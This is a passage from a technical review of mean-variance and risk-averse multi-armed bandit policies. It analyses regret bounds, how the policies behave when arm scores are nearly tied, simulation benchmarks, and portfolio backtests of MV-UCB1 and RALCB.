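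The theorem as stated allows several arms to tie for best, but its bound can fail when they do. If one arm always returns 0 and another always returns 1, they tie at ρ = 0 and the stated regret bound is zero. RALCB would pull them about equally often, so its rewards would have a variance of about 1/4. The guarantee requires a single best arm, or at least that all tied arms have the same mean.

### Does φ-LCB cover the standard-deviation score?

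MV-LCB, MV-UCB and RALCB all subtract the variance. Zimin and colleagues instead prove a guarantee for any continuous function of an arm's mean and variance, and they state it for losses rather than rewards.

The φ-LCB policy bounds the combined error in the mean and variance by 6ε, with ε for the mean and 5ε for the variance. It also requires an increasing function φ such that if the mean and variance together are off by z, the score is off by at most φ(z). The exploration bonus is φ(6ε).

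The standard deviation is a continuous function of the variance, so the theorem covers ρμ − (1 − ρ)σ for every ρ, including arms with σ = 0. But the square root is infinitely steep at zero. Overestimating the variance by 0.01 raises the standard deviation by 0.1 if the true variance is 0, but by only about 0.012 if the true standard deviation is 0.4. To cover every value of the variance, φ(z) has to be a multiple of √z.

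Zimin and colleagues treat this case explicitly, for a mean loss plus λ standard deviations, and set the multiple to the larger of 1 and λ. That is slightly too small. Take λ = 1 and compare a constant loss of 0 with a fair coin that gives a loss of 0 or 1. Their scores differ by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while the supposed maximum is √(0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.87. A multiple of √(1 + λ²) is large enough. In the units of MV-UCB1, it becomes L = √(ρ² + (1 − ρ)²). With δ = 1/T², the bonus is then

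L√6 · (log T / N_i)^(1/4),

and, with probability at least 1 − 4K/T, the regret is at most

576 L⁴ log T · Σ 1/g_i³ + Σ g_i.

This guarantee is logarithmic for the standard-deviation score, but it applies to a policy other than MV-UCB1, one whose bonus shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pulls. At ρ = 0.5 and T = 10,000, an arm with 5,000 pulls still has a bonus of about 0.36, six times that of MV-UCB1. At ρ = 0.8, where A's gap under this score is 0.18, the upper bound on A's pulls is about 2.3 million, compared with the 3,270 derived for MV-UCB1 with its bonus widened by 2 − ρ.

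Most of that difference is avoidable. φ-LCB bounds the error in the variance by the same amount for every arm, then takes a square root. Maurer and Pontil's inequality bounds the standard deviation directly, with a margin that shrinks like 1/√N_i even at σ = 0.

Tan and colleagues describe another general approach, which applies to risk measures that change at most in proportion to the distance between two distributions. Mean minus standard deviation doesn't meet this condition. For example, a ticket that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is only p away from a sure payoff of 0, but its standard deviation is about √p, which is much larger when p is small.

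The guarantee for φ-LCB concerns arm-based regret, so it doesn't bound the standard deviation of the whole reward sequence, though the pull counts allow a rough estimate of it. If the best arm has a positive standard deviation, order log T pulls of worse arms raise the sequence's standard deviation by an amount that adds up to order log T over the run. If the best arm is constant, like cash, the same number of volatile pulls can add up to order √(T log T). A standard deviation near zero therefore causes problems both in estimating the score and in the sequence's standard deviation, but a better inequality can remove only the first problem.

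A second policy, φ-LCB2, handles scores that jump, such as those that impose a ceiling on variance. It pulls each arm until the arm's variance is clearly above or below the ceiling, which takes many pulls when the two are close. For a ceiling of 0.30 on the standard deviation, arm B's variance is 0.017 below the limit, and the bound on this first phase exceeds ten million pulls of B. The guarantee doesn't apply if an arm lies exactly on the ceiling.

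### What is proved for MV-UCB1

None of these theorems covers MV-UCB1 as Cuonzo and Deliu define it, because the results for variance penalties use a different score and the result for φ-LCB uses a different bonus. But at ρ = 1 the policy is UCB1, so Auer and colleagues' theorem applies.

For rewards in [0, 1] and ρ between about 0.59 and 1, the inequalities of Hoeffding and of Maurer and Pontil are enough to prove a logarithmic bound without changing the bonus. The policy then pulls a worse arm at most about 8 log T / g_i² times, plus a constant that grows without limit as ρ falls towards 0.59. The difference between N_i and N_i − 1 in Maurer and Pontil's inequality does not invalidate the bound. While an arm has fewer than 2 log t pulls, its bonus exceeds 1, which is more than the largest possible error in the score, and after that the difference soon becomes negligible.

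This argument fails for ρ below 0.59, but the policy may still work there, because the argument treats every possible pull count separately and so overstates the total risk. Grouping nearby counts might extend the argument to lower ρ, but that would require a version of Maurer and Pontil's inequality that holds for a range of counts at once.

The table lists the rates for fixed arms and a single best arm. "Derived" marks results that follow from published inequalities but are not published theorems.

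| Policy | Penalty | Main assumptions | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV-LCB | Variance | Rewards in [0, 1], known T | log T for pseudo-regret, √(T log T) for regret |
| MV-UCB | Variance | Sub-Gaussian squared deviations, known concentration constant | log T |
| RALCB | Variance | Sub-Gaussian rewards, known θ | log T in expectation |
| φ-LCB | Standard deviation | Rewards in [0, 1], known T | log T, arm-based, with constant 1/g_i³ |
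| MV-UCB1, bonus widened by 2 − ρ | Standard deviation | Rewards in [0, 1] | log T, arm-based (derived) |
| MV-UCB1, unchanged, ρ above 0.59 | Standard deviation | Rewards in [0, 1] | log T, arm-based (derived; a published theorem at ρ = 1) |
| MV-UCB1, unchanged, ρ below 0.59 | Standard deviation | Rewards in [0, 1] | No bound from these arguments |

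## What happens when two arms have nearly equal scores

In an ordinary bandit, a policy loses nothing by pulling either of two arms with the same mean, and if the means differ slightly, each wrong pull loses very little reward. With a mean-variance score, two arms can tie while having very different means. The policy then keeps pulling both, and the rewards jump between two levels. For a user who dislikes volatility within a run, these jumps are a harm called the exploration risk, and a longer run doesn't remove it. Arm-based regret counts only score gaps, so ties add nothing to it.

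### Two constant arms

Sani and colleagues illustrate the problem using two arms that pay different constant amounts and a policy that minimises variance (ρ̃ = 0). Both sample variances are always zero, so the index consists only of the exploration bonus. The arm with fewer pulls has the larger bonus, so MV-LCB alternates between the arms and pulls each one T/2 times.

If the two payments differ by d, the rewards have a variance of d²/4, while playing either arm alone would give zero variance. The regret is therefore d²/4 per round, however long the run, and the logarithmic guarantees don't apply because they don't cover ties. For arms that pay 0 and 1, the regret per round is 0.25, the largest variance that rewards in [0, 1] can have, and the cumulative regret after 10,000 rounds is 2,500.

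MV-UCB1 at ρ = 0 alternates in the same way. If the user judges the sequence by its standard deviation, the loss is d/2 per round.

UCB1 does far better in the ordinary problem, even with the worst-case gap between the arms. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, proved that its regret with two arms at that gap is about 0.32√(T log T) for large T. For 10,000 rounds, this formula gives about 97.

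This loss can also occur when the arms' rewards vary. With a variance penalty at ρ̃ = 0.5 (ρ = 1/3), arms A and C both have a score of 0.24. Splitting the pulls evenly between them loses 0.0225 per round, or 225 over 10,000 rounds.

### How close is too close

Two arms with slightly different scores behave like tied arms until the run is long enough to separate them. Kalvit and Zeevi showed that the share of pulls each arm gets from a UCB policy approaches a fixed value, which depends on how the gap compares with √(log T / T). For UCB1 and two arms, the better arm's share λ solves

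1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = gap · √(T / (2 log T)).

This is the earlier equation for forecasting pull counts, written in terms of shares. The theorem is about sample means, so it is only an approximation for MV-UCB1. Applied to A and C, whose scores under MV-UCB1 are equal at ρ = 0.5, it gives:

| Worse arm's share | Gap at T = 10,000 | Values of ρ with at least this share | Gap at T = 1,000,000 | Values of ρ with at least this share |
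|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.012 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.0015 | 0.497 to 0.503 |
| 25% | 0.036 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.0044 | 0.493 to 0.507 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.011 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

At ρ = 0.55, which is past the switching point, the worse arm will still get more than a quarter of the pulls in a run of 10,000 rounds.

Cuonzo and Deliu argue that near-ties are normal in finance, where expected returns differ little and the noise is large. Alternating between two nearly tied arms adds more variance when their means are further apart. In their data, the equal split of funds has a daily mean 0.0003 above that of cash, so alternating between the two adds about 0.00000002 to the variance of daily returns, which is negligible next to the equal split's own variance of 0.00007.

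A standard-deviation penalty changes this conclusion, because mixing arms with different volatilities also lowers the score of the sequence. At the switching point of 0.965, cash and the equal split both score zero, but an even mixture of them scores about −0.00006 per day, equivalent to losing a fifth of the equal split's mean return.

### Exploring first and then committing

Since the damage comes from continuing to use both arms, the obvious remedy is to stop. ExpExp, the second policy of Sani and colleagues, pulls every arm equally often for a fixed number of rounds, and then pulls the arm with the best sample score until the end. The two-arm trial at the start of this report worked in the same way, but its length depended on the unknown gap. ExpExp sets the length of the exploration phase to

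K(T/14)^(2/3)

rounds, which requires only the horizon. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, each arm gets about 80 exploratory pulls.

On the arms that always pay 0 and 1, ExpExp's cumulative regret is about 79, compared with 2,500 for MV-LCB.

Sani and colleagues state that the expected pseudo-regret of ExpExp is at most 2K·T^(2/3) on the cumulative scale, for any reward distributions on [0, 1]. The constants are less certain than the order, because the proof in their appendix gives an exploration phase of K(T/4)^(2/3) rounds and a bound of 3K·T^(2/3). The proof also compares only sample variances, so strictly it covers only ρ̃ = 0. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the smaller bound is about 1,860. The larger is about 2,790, which exceeds the regret of 2,500 from alternating between 0 and 1.

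The order T^(2/3) comes from a trade-off between exploring too much and committing to the worse arm. If each arm gets n exploratory pulls, the loss from exploring is proportional to n, because each pull of an arm with a different mean adds to the exploration risk even if the scores are equal. After n pulls the scores are uncertain by about 1/√n, so the policy may commit to an arm that is worse by that much and lose T/√n over the run. The two losses are equal when n is about T^(2/3).

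Sani and colleagues simulated variance minimisation on a grid of problems with two Gaussian arms to compare the policies' worst-case regret. One arm had mean 1.5 and a variance between 0 and 0.25, and the other had a mean between 0.4 and 1.5 and variance 0.25. The score gap therefore ranged from 0 to 0.25 and the difference in means from 0 to 1.1. For each combination of policy and horizon, with horizons from 50 to 250,000 rounds, they picked the problem with the highest regret, averaged over 500 runs.

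ExpExp's worst regret per round kept falling as the horizon grew, while MV-LCB's levelled off at a constant. At the grid's worst point, where the gap is zero and the means differ by 1.1, splitting pulls evenly between the arms gives a regret of about 0.30 per round. Where the gap was large, MV-LCB's regret approached zero faster than ExpExp's, because ExpExp's exploration phase is fixed in advance at 80 pulls per arm for 10,000 rounds and about 1,720 for a million, however obvious the better arm is.

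### MV-DSEE and exact ties

Vakili and Zhao describe MV-DSEE, which spreads its exploration over the run. It cycles through all the arms in some rounds and pulls the arm with the best sample score in the others. About T^(2/3) exploration rounds are meant to give a worst-case regret of order T^(2/3). For arms that stay fixed as T grows, Vakili and Zhao instead use f(T) log T exploration rounds, where f grows without limit but as slowly as the designer likes, and they state a regret of order f(T) log T.

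MV-DSEE is proposed as an alternative for exact ties, where MV-UCB's regret is linear, but the argument for it doesn't seem to cover that case. The argument is that every arm except the best gets few pulls. When two arms tie for best, either can be labelled the best, so the argument would imply that both get few pulls, which is impossible if they are the only two arms.

When two arms have nearly equal scores, the leading arm can change during the run. Suppose two arms tie, and the policy has made about t^(2/3) exploratory pulls by round t and estimates the scores from those pulls. A normal approximation then gives a 21% chance that the leader halfway through the run is not the leader at the end. In those runs, both arms can get a large share of the pulls, and the exploration risk doesn't vanish. For the T^(2/3) result, Vakili and Zhao rely on the analysis of ExpExp, which does all its exploration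 first and then stays with one arm. This makes ExpExp the safer choice when ties are likely.

### Why no policy can beat T^(2/3) in the worst case

Sani and colleagues left open whether a better worst-case rate was possible. Vakili and Zhao proved that it isn't by showing that for any policy and any sufficiently long horizon T, some problem gives a regret of at least a constant times T^(2/3).

The proof uses two problems that are nearly impossible to tell apart. Both contain the same Gaussian arm, with mean 3/4 and variance 3/16 − 4g², where g is a small number. The other arm is a coin that pays 1 with probability 1/4 + 2g in the first problem and 1/4 − 2g in the second. When only variance counts, the Gaussian arm is better by g in the first problem, and the coin is better by g in the second.

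The policy can tell which problem it faces only by pulling the coin, and it needs about 1/g² pulls to do so. If the Gaussian arm is better, each of those pulls adds about 1/4 to the regret, because the means differ by about 1/2, so the total is of order 1/g². A policy that pulls the coin far fewer times can't recognise the problem in which the coin is better, and its regret there is about gT. The two regrets are equal when g is about T^(−1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3). Vakili and Zhao adjust the distributions to extend the proof to other values of ρ̃.

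In the ordinary bandit problem, each pull of the worse arm adds only the gap g to the regret, so 1/g² exploratory pulls add 1/g. This equals gT, the regret from pulling the worse arm in all T rounds, when g is 1/√T, which gives the familiar worst-case rate of √T. At a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, ignoring constants.

### Committing doesn't remove risk across runs

Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2018), in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, found that the worst case is even harder when regret is defined using the variance of each round's reward across possible runs. If a policy pulls the worse of two arms with probability q in some round, that round adds qg + q(1 − q)d² to the regret, where d is again the difference in means. The second term is the variance that comes from the policy's choice of arm.

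Under this measure, for every policy there is a bandit problem on which its regret is at least T/(4e), or about 0.09 per round, even if the policy observes the rewards of all arms. The T^(2/3) rate of ExpExp is consistent with this bound because it concerns variance within a run, not the risk of committing to different arms in different runs.

The same paper analyses an elimination policy, CB-AE, which pulls all remaining arms equally often in a fixed order and drops an arm once the confidence bounds show that it is worse. If two arms tie exactly, CB-AE normally keeps both and follows the same schedule in every run, so its regret under the across-run measure is zero. It still fails when the gap is near 1/√T, because some runs then drop one arm and others keep both. For a user who dislikes volatility within a run, CB-AE has the same fault as MV-LCB because it keeps using both arms.

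### Can one policy achieve both rates?

MV-UCB achieves the logarithmic rate when one arm is clearly best, and ExpExp achieves T^(2/3) in the worst case. Vakili and Zhao left open whether a single policy can achieve both rates without changing its parameters. The 2018 paper doesn't answer this question because it changes the definition of regret.

Thompson sampling, which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far, does not obviously solve the problem. Zhu and Tan (2020), in *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits*, report that their versions attain the theoretical limits in some parameter regimes. But Kalvit and Zeevi found that ordinary Thompson sampling splits the pulls unpredictably between tied arms. In simulations with two identical coins, one coin's share of 10,000 pulls ranged from almost nothing to almost everything. If a mean-variance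 version made every share equally likely, the average exploration risk would be d²/6, only a third less than with an even split.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a different problem, studied in *Bandit Labor Training* (Ozbay and Kamble, 2020), in which a platform has a limited number of training jobs and wants to produce one highly skilled worker. The objective is to maximize the largest total reward from any single arm, so pulls of other arms are wasted, however good those arms are. Regret again grows at least as fast as log T for fixed arms and at least as fast as T^(2/3) in the worst case. UCB1 again fails when arms are tied because it trains all the workers equally. The paper's policy, ADA-ETC, uses confidence bounds to guide exploration and to decide when to stop and commit to one arm. It achieves both rates, up to a factor that depends on the number of arms.

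A similar design should work for mean-variance regret with two arms and a known horizon. The policy pulls the arms in turn until the confidence bounds on their scores no longer overlap, or until each arm has had about T^(2/3) pulls, then commits to the arm with the better sample score. If the gap between the scores is fixed, the bounds separate after on the order of log T pulls. If the gap is tiny, exploration adds regret of at most order T^(2/3). By then, the policy is likely to choose the worse arm only if the gap is at most about T^(−1/3), so a wrong choice also adds regret of order T^(2/3) over the rest of the run. This argument is a sketch from standard inequalities, not a published theorem.

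It would also help little in short runs. At ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the bounds from the earlier derivation for MV-UCB1 separate within T^(2/3) pulls only if the sample scores differ by at least about 0.6. In Ozbay and Kamble's simulations, plain UCB1 bounds likewise sometimes gave no improvement over a fixed exploration phase. ADA-ETC uses bounds they tuned for the purpose.

### What to do about alternation

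1. Compare the two halves of the pull log. With a score gap of 0.30, MV-UCB1 should pull the worse arm about 130 times in the first 5,000 rounds and about 25 times in the next 5,000. If two arms tie, each gets about 2,500 pulls in both halves. The shares converge very slowly, so a somewhat uneven split doesn't rule out a tie.
2. Estimate the cost. If one of two arms has a share p of the pulls, multiply p(1 − p) by the squared difference between their sample means. If the result is negligible and the user has a variance penalty, leave the policy alone. With a standard-deviation penalty, compare the score of the whole sequence with the scores of the arms.
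3. Check whether c is too large, since this also produces nearly equal counts. Resample each arm's rewards to estimate the standard error of the difference in scores. If the difference is several standard errors, the arms are not tied and c should be smaller. Kalvit and Zeevi's results support ordinary confidence intervals for the means of nearly tied arms under UCB, but not under Thompson sampling.
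4. If the tie is real and expensive, commit to one arm, add a switching cost or move ρ.

Committing to one arm is usually the best response. Playing the wrong arm loses at most the score gap in each remaining round, so committing is reasonable once the largest plausible gap is smaller than the exploration risk. For A and C at ρ̃ = 0.5, the standard error of C's score is about 0.44/√N, and two standard errors fall below the exploration risk of 0.0225 after about 1,500 pulls of C. After committing, the policy stops learning about the other arm, so it won't detect any improvement in that arm.

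With a switching cost, the policy changes arms only if another arm's index exceeds the current arm's by some margin. This mostly makes the blocks of pulls longer, which doesn't reduce the exploration risk if each arm's total share of pulls stays the same. Ozbay and Kamble make a similar point about an algorithm that switches only about log log T times and still has linear regret on their problem. A switching cost makes sense when each switch costs money, as with trading fees, but it also delays the correction of mistakes.

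Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.65 widens the gap between A and C. Under MV-UCB1, this reduces the worse arm's share to about 10% over 10,000 rounds and the exploration risk from 0.0225 to about 0.008. If the user was indifferent between the two arms, they lose nothing by favouring C. But the new ρ requires only 0.54 units of mean per unit of standard deviation, instead of 1. Because it applies to every arm, it can promote a volatile third arm that the user would have rejected.

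## Judging the policy by simulations and market data

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the arms and so knows which one has the best score. Market data have more realistic rewards, but nobody knows the true means and there is only one history to test on. Cuonzo and Deliu test MV-UCB1 only on market data. The simulations below all use related policies with a variance penalty.

### Fifteen Gaussian arms

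The most detailed benchmark uses the fifteen Gaussian arms from the earlier discussion of switching points. The last two columns give the values of the mixing parameter at which each arm scores best, first with a variance penalty and then with MV-UCB1's standard-deviation penalty.

| Arm | Mean | Variance | Best when ρ̃ is (variance penalty) | Best when ρ is (MV-UCB1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | below 0.24 | below 0.31 |
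| 2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | never | never |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.28 | never | never |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.23 | never | never |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.72 | never | never |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.19 | never | never |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.36 to 0.71 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.44 | never | never |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.53 | never | never |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.71 to 1.56 | 0.45 to 0.57 |
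| 12 | 0.56 | 0.36 | never | never |
| 13 | 0.67 | 0.56 | never | never |
| 14 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.56 to 4.5 | 0.57 to 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.85 | above 4.5 | above 0.74 |

Hu and colleagues look most closely at ρ̃ = 0.001, 1 and 1,000, where the best arms are 1, 11 and 15. They write that these settings keep rewards in [0, 1] with 95% confidence, but the listed variances are far too large for that. Arm 15 gives a reward in that range only about 39% of the time, and no arm exceeds 81%. This matters because the theory behind MV-LCB's bonus assumes rewards in [0, 1].

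Sani and colleagues compared MV-LCB with ExpExp, which explores first and then commits, on two sets of fifteen arms with ρ̃ between 0 and 10. They measured each problem's difficulty by the sum of 1/g_i², since the bound on pulls of a worse arm i is proportional to 1/g_i². The results were consistent with the theory. MV-LCB approached the best arm faster on the set with large score gaps, but ExpExp eventually did better at some values of ρ̃ when the gaps were small.

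### RALCB against MV-LCB

Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to compare MV-LCB with RALCB, their own policy for sub-Gaussian rewards. At ρ̃ = 0, RALCB pulled the best arm 27,443 times and MV-LCB pulled it 4,363 times. At ρ̃ = 1, the counts were 14,078 and 3,454. RALCB also had lower average regret over 1,000 runs, but its advantage shrank as ρ̃ increased. At ρ̃ = 1,000, the two policies performed similarly, and MV-LCB pulled arm 15 in 22,690 rounds.

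The pull counts come from a single run and add up to 30,000, although the text gives a horizon of 10,000. The run probably lasted 30,000 rounds, as the other experiments on these arms did. If so, RALCB pulled the best arm in 91% of rounds at ρ̃ = 0, and MV-LCB pulled it in 15%.

Hu and colleagues conclude that both policies separate good arms from bad ones better when ρ̃ is small. Their counts for MV-LCB show the opposite, since it chose the best arm in 15% of pulls at ρ̃ = 0 and 76% at ρ̃ = 1,000.

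The benchmark also contains a near-tie at ρ̃ = 0.3, where arms 1 and 8 score within 0.011 of arm 4, the best arm. RALCB made 12,891 pulls of arm 4 (mean 0.27), 5,634 of arm 1 (mean 0.10) and 7,041 of arm 8 (mean 0.41). Counting only these pulls, the exploration risk is about 0.012 per round, more than twice the average score gap of 0.005.

### Testing the comparison

We can check whether RALCB is really so much better by using the earlier method of forecasting pull counts in reverse. Late in a run, the indices of all the arms are nearly equal, so we can calculate the size of the bonus from the counts.

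With δ = 1/T², the theorem of Sani and colleagues gives MV-LCB a bonus of (5 + ρ̃)√(log T / N_i). The pseudocode of Hu and colleagues uses (5 + ρ̃)√(8 log T / N_i), which is √8, or about 2.8, times as wide. Their counts at ρ̃ = 0 fit neither formula and imply a bonus about 2.0 times as wide as the theorem's, so their code may differ from the pseudocode. In either case, the MV-LCB baseline explored more than the theorem requires.

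RALCB's bonus depends on θ, the Gaussian spread meant to cover the tails of every arm. Hu and colleagues don't say which θ they used in the simulations. For a Gaussian arm, θ must be at least the standard deviation, so arm 15, whose variance is 0.85, needs θ of at least 0.92. If the simulations used the index as published, the counts imply θ of about 0.11 at ρ̃ = 0, 0.18 at ρ̃ = 1 and 0.35 at ρ̃ = 10. All three values are too small, and no single θ fits the whole table.

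The published bonus fits the counts much better without its largest term, the one with the factor 32. With a θ of about 0.65, it then reproduces them reasonably well at every ρ̃ from 0 to 10. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the simulated policy lacked that term. Even then, 0.65 is below the required 0.92, so the regret guarantee doesn't cover the policy that produced these results.

The next table lists the predicted number of pulls of arm 1 over 30,000 rounds at ρ̃ = 0, calculated from the equal-index condition without new simulations.

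| Policy and bonus | Forecast pulls of arm 1 | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| MV-LCB, √8 times the theorem's bonus | 3,600 | |
| MV-LCB, twice the theorem's bonus | 4,400 | 4,363 |
| MV-LCB, the theorem's bonus | 7,900 | |
| MV-LCB, a quarter of the theorem's bonus | 22,900 | |
| RALCB as published, θ = 0.92 | 2,300 | |
| RALCB without its largest term, θ = 0.65 | 27,400 | 27,443 |

With a valid θ, RALCB would pull the best arm less often than the MV-LCB baseline and barely more often than an even split, which gives each arm 2,000 pulls. MV-LCB would close most of the gap if its bonus were cut to a quarter, which was sufficient in the earlier calculation at ρ̃ = 0 for rewards in [0, 1]. The comparison is good evidence that a small bonus works better than a large one on these arms, but it provides little evidence about which policy has the better design.

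The choice of baseline is also questionable. Hu and colleagues left out two competing methods, including Zhu and Tan's Thompson sampling policies, because these specifically target Gaussian arms, but all fifteen arms in the benchmark are Gaussian.

Two other simulations are less controversial. In one, RALCB's average regret grew almost linearly with the number of arms, as its bound predicts. In the other, correlation between the arms made no difference, which is unsurprising because the policy receives only one arm's reward in each round.

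### Giving up average reward for lower volatility

Vakili and Zhao use four Gaussian arms to illustrate the effect of the risk tolerance ρ̃. The arms have means of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, 1, 2 and 2. In sample runs of MV-UCB, a lower ρ̃ gave steadier rewards with a lower average.

The change occurs because the arm with the best score switches at ρ̃ = 1.5, from the fourth arm above that value (mean 3, standard deviation 2) to the second arm below it (mean 1, standard deviation 1). Once the policy has learned which arm scores best, lowering ρ̃ past 1.5 therefore halves the volatility and cuts the average reward by two thirds. Other changes in ρ̃ have little effect on the long-run rewards, although at exactly zero the first two arms tie and the policy keeps using both.

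In a second simulation, Vakili and Zhao fixed the means of two arms at 0 and 0.5 and varied the gap between their scores. MV-UCB's regret increased as the gap shrank, which is consistent with the policy's failure when scores are nearly tied.

### How investors measure performance

The market tests use the financial measures introduced earlier. A total return of 0.337 means 100 dollars became 133.70 dollars, and a maximum drawdown of 0.117 means wealth fell at most 11.7% below an earlier high. The Sharpe ratios use yearly returns, usually after subtracting a risk-free interest rate.

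The best strategy can depend on which of these measures is used. Moving half of a portfolio into cash roughly halves both its return and its drawdown but leaves its Sharpe ratio unchanged if the risk-free rate is zero.

### RALCB on stocks and sector funds

Hu and colleagues ran RALCB on weekly returns of 30 large American stocks from 1996 to 2021 and on daily returns of 22 sector funds from 2006 to 2022. They compared it with policies that ignore risk and with an equal split across all arms.

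| Test | Strategy | Final wealth | Yearly volatility | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | UCB | 2.36 | 0.378 | −0.08 | 0.919 |
| Stocks | RALCB | 7.50 | 0.293 | 0.15 | 0.743 |
| Stocks | Equal split | 7.35 | 0.192 | 0.73 | 0.298 |
| Funds | UCB | 2.56 | 0.100 | −0.28 | 0.658 |
| Funds | RALCB | 4.86 | 0.082 | −0.14 | 0.421 |
| Funds | Equal split | 3.76 | 0.106 | −0.22 | 0.562 |

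On the stocks, RALCB earned slightly more than the equal split but at one point lost 74% of its wealth, a poor result for a policy meant to avoid risk. Hu and colleagues attribute its higher volatility to holding only one stock at a time, which gives up diversification.

RALCB did better on the funds, but the reported figures are inconsistent. If wealth starts at 1, growth to 4.86 over 16.4 years is about 10% a year, well above the assumed risk-free rate of 4.38%, so the Sharpe ratio should be positive. The figures for the equal split have the same problem.

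Hu and colleagues present these tests only as a check that RALCB works on data with unknown distributions. They point out that stock prices are public, so an investor can see every arm's return without using a bandit policy.

### MV-UCB1 on three portfolios

Cuonzo and Deliu tested MV-UCB1 on the three arms described earlier: cash, an equal split across ten exchange-traded funds, and a Markowitz portfolio of the same funds. The funds cover American and foreign shares, government and emerging-market bonds, gold, other commodities and real estate. The policy chose one arm per day from January 2018 to February 2025, about 1,800 trading days, with c = 0.1 and β = 4.

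| Strategy | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Calmar ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0.223 | 0.392 | 0.129 | 0.226 |
| MV-UCB1 | 0.337 | 0.612 | 0.117 | 0.361 |
| MV-UCB1, penalty only in bear markets | 1.044 | 1.591 | 0.082 | 1.317 |
| Holding the equal split | 0.677 | 0.627 | 0.266 | 0.289 |
| Holding the Markowitz portfolio | 0.155 | 0.278 | 0.222 | 0.094 |

MV-UCB1 beat UCB1 on all four measures. It earned half as much as holding the equal split, with less than half the drawdown and almost the same Sharpe ratio.

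An investor could have had much the same result without a learning policy. Judging by the Sharpe ratios and returns, a fixed mix of about 55% in the equal split and 45% in cash would have matched MV-UCB1's volatility and returned about 35%. Its drawdown would have been somewhat larger, at around 0.15.

### Why the means are nearly invisible

Near round 1,800, when each arm has been pulled about 600 times, the exploration bonus is about 0.016, as calculated earlier. That is about fifty times the largest difference between the arms' mean daily returns, which is 0.0003. One more pull lowers an arm's bonus by about 0.000013, so an arm whose mean is 0.0003 higher gets only about 23 extra pulls. The sampling error in the equal split's mean is also about 0.0003 after 600 pulls, so those extra pulls could easily go to the wrong arm.

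The volatility penalty has more effect, but it doesn't dominate either. The equal-index condition gives these approximate pull counts after 1,800 rounds:

| ρ | Cash | Markowitz portfolio | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (UCB1) | 590 | 597 | 613 |
| 0.5 | 784 | 545 | 472 |
| 0 | 983 | 465 | 352 |

Cash has the best score at both ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0, but the policy pulls it only 44% and 55% of the time, respectively. With this bonus, the policy cannot settle on one arm within seven years for any ρ.

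UCB1 should therefore perform much like a policy that picks one of the three portfolios at random every day. Random picking would be expected to give a total return of about 25% and a Sharpe ratio of about 0.38, and UCB1's results were 22% and 0.39. Because of luck in the daily picks, random picking would return between about 5% and 48% in roughly two thirds of runs, and MV-UCB1's 34% is well within that range.

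The penalty probably doesn't explain MV-UCB1's higher *return* either. It moves pulls from the funds to cash, which earned nothing, so at ρ = 0.5 the forecast return falls to about 20%. MV-UCB1 must have held the funds on better days than average. It may have reacted usefully to changes in volatility, but one history isn't enough to distinguish that from luck. With seven years of daily returns, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.37, which is larger than the 0.22 difference between MV-UCB1 and UCB1.

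A reader can't work out the unreported ρ from the results. Even UCB1, for which ρ is 1, had lower volatility than its forecast pull counts imply, probably because the outcome depends heavily on which arm a policy held during a few very volatile days. The paper is also inconsistent about the bonus. Its pseudocode for the bear-market version leaves out c and the factor of 2, which would make the bonus about fourteen times as large. Cuonzo and Deliu have published their code, which should settle both points.

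The market data results ignore trading costs, which could matter a great deal. When the indices are nearly equal, small changes in them decide the next pull, so the policy switches often. If UCB1 changed portfolio on two days out of three, a cost of 0.01% per change would reduce its total return from 22% to about 8%.

### A penalty that applies only in bear markets

The best MV-UCB1 result came from a regime-aware version. Cuonzo and Deliu fit a hidden Markov model to returns of the S&P 500, which tracks large American companies. In this model, the market moves between three unobserved states, which they call bull, neutral and bear, each with its own typical return and volatility. The policy uses the UCB1 index in bull and neutral markets and switches to the MV-UCB1 index in bear markets, when prices are turbulent.

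This probably works well even though the bonus outweighs the scores because a penalty too small to change the overall shares much can still determine *when* the policy pulls each arm. Suppose all three arms have 600 pulls and a bear market begins. At ρ = 0.5, the penalty puts cash ahead by about 0.003, enough to keep the policy in cash for around 280 days in a row before another arm's bonus makes up the difference. When the market recovers, the penalty disappears. Cash now has more pulls and a smaller bonus, so the policy holds the two fund portfolios until the counts are even again.

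The policy thus "explores" cash mostly in bear markets and the funds mostly at other times. Cuonzo and Deliu report that it often moved into cash during bear periods. This is useful to an investor, but it is mainly due to the model that detects the regimes. The results don't include a natural baseline, a rule that holds cash in bear markets and the equal split otherwise.

A Sharpe ratio of 1.59 is high enough that the timing of the regime detection should be the first thing to check. By the published formula, each day's regime depends on returns up to and including that day. If the policy uses this regime to choose the portfolio that earns the same day's return, it can move to cash based on a fall that an investor could not yet have observed. Fitting the model once to the whole period would also leak future information. Cuonzo and Deliu say that they fit it to past returns, but their description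 doesn't make clear whether the policy acts on the previous day's regime.

### A checklist for a fair test

1. Report every setting. A reader needs the formula for the score, ρ, the reward unit, the length of a round, c, β and the number of initial pulls.
2. Start with arms whose best score is known. The fifteen Gaussian arms are suitable, and near-ties and rare losses should be added. With ρ = 0.5, c = 1, β = 4 and 30,000 rounds, the equal-index condition forecasts that MV-UCB1 will pull arm 11, the best, about 8,600 times and arm 8 about 5,500 times. A result far from this suggests a mistake in the code.
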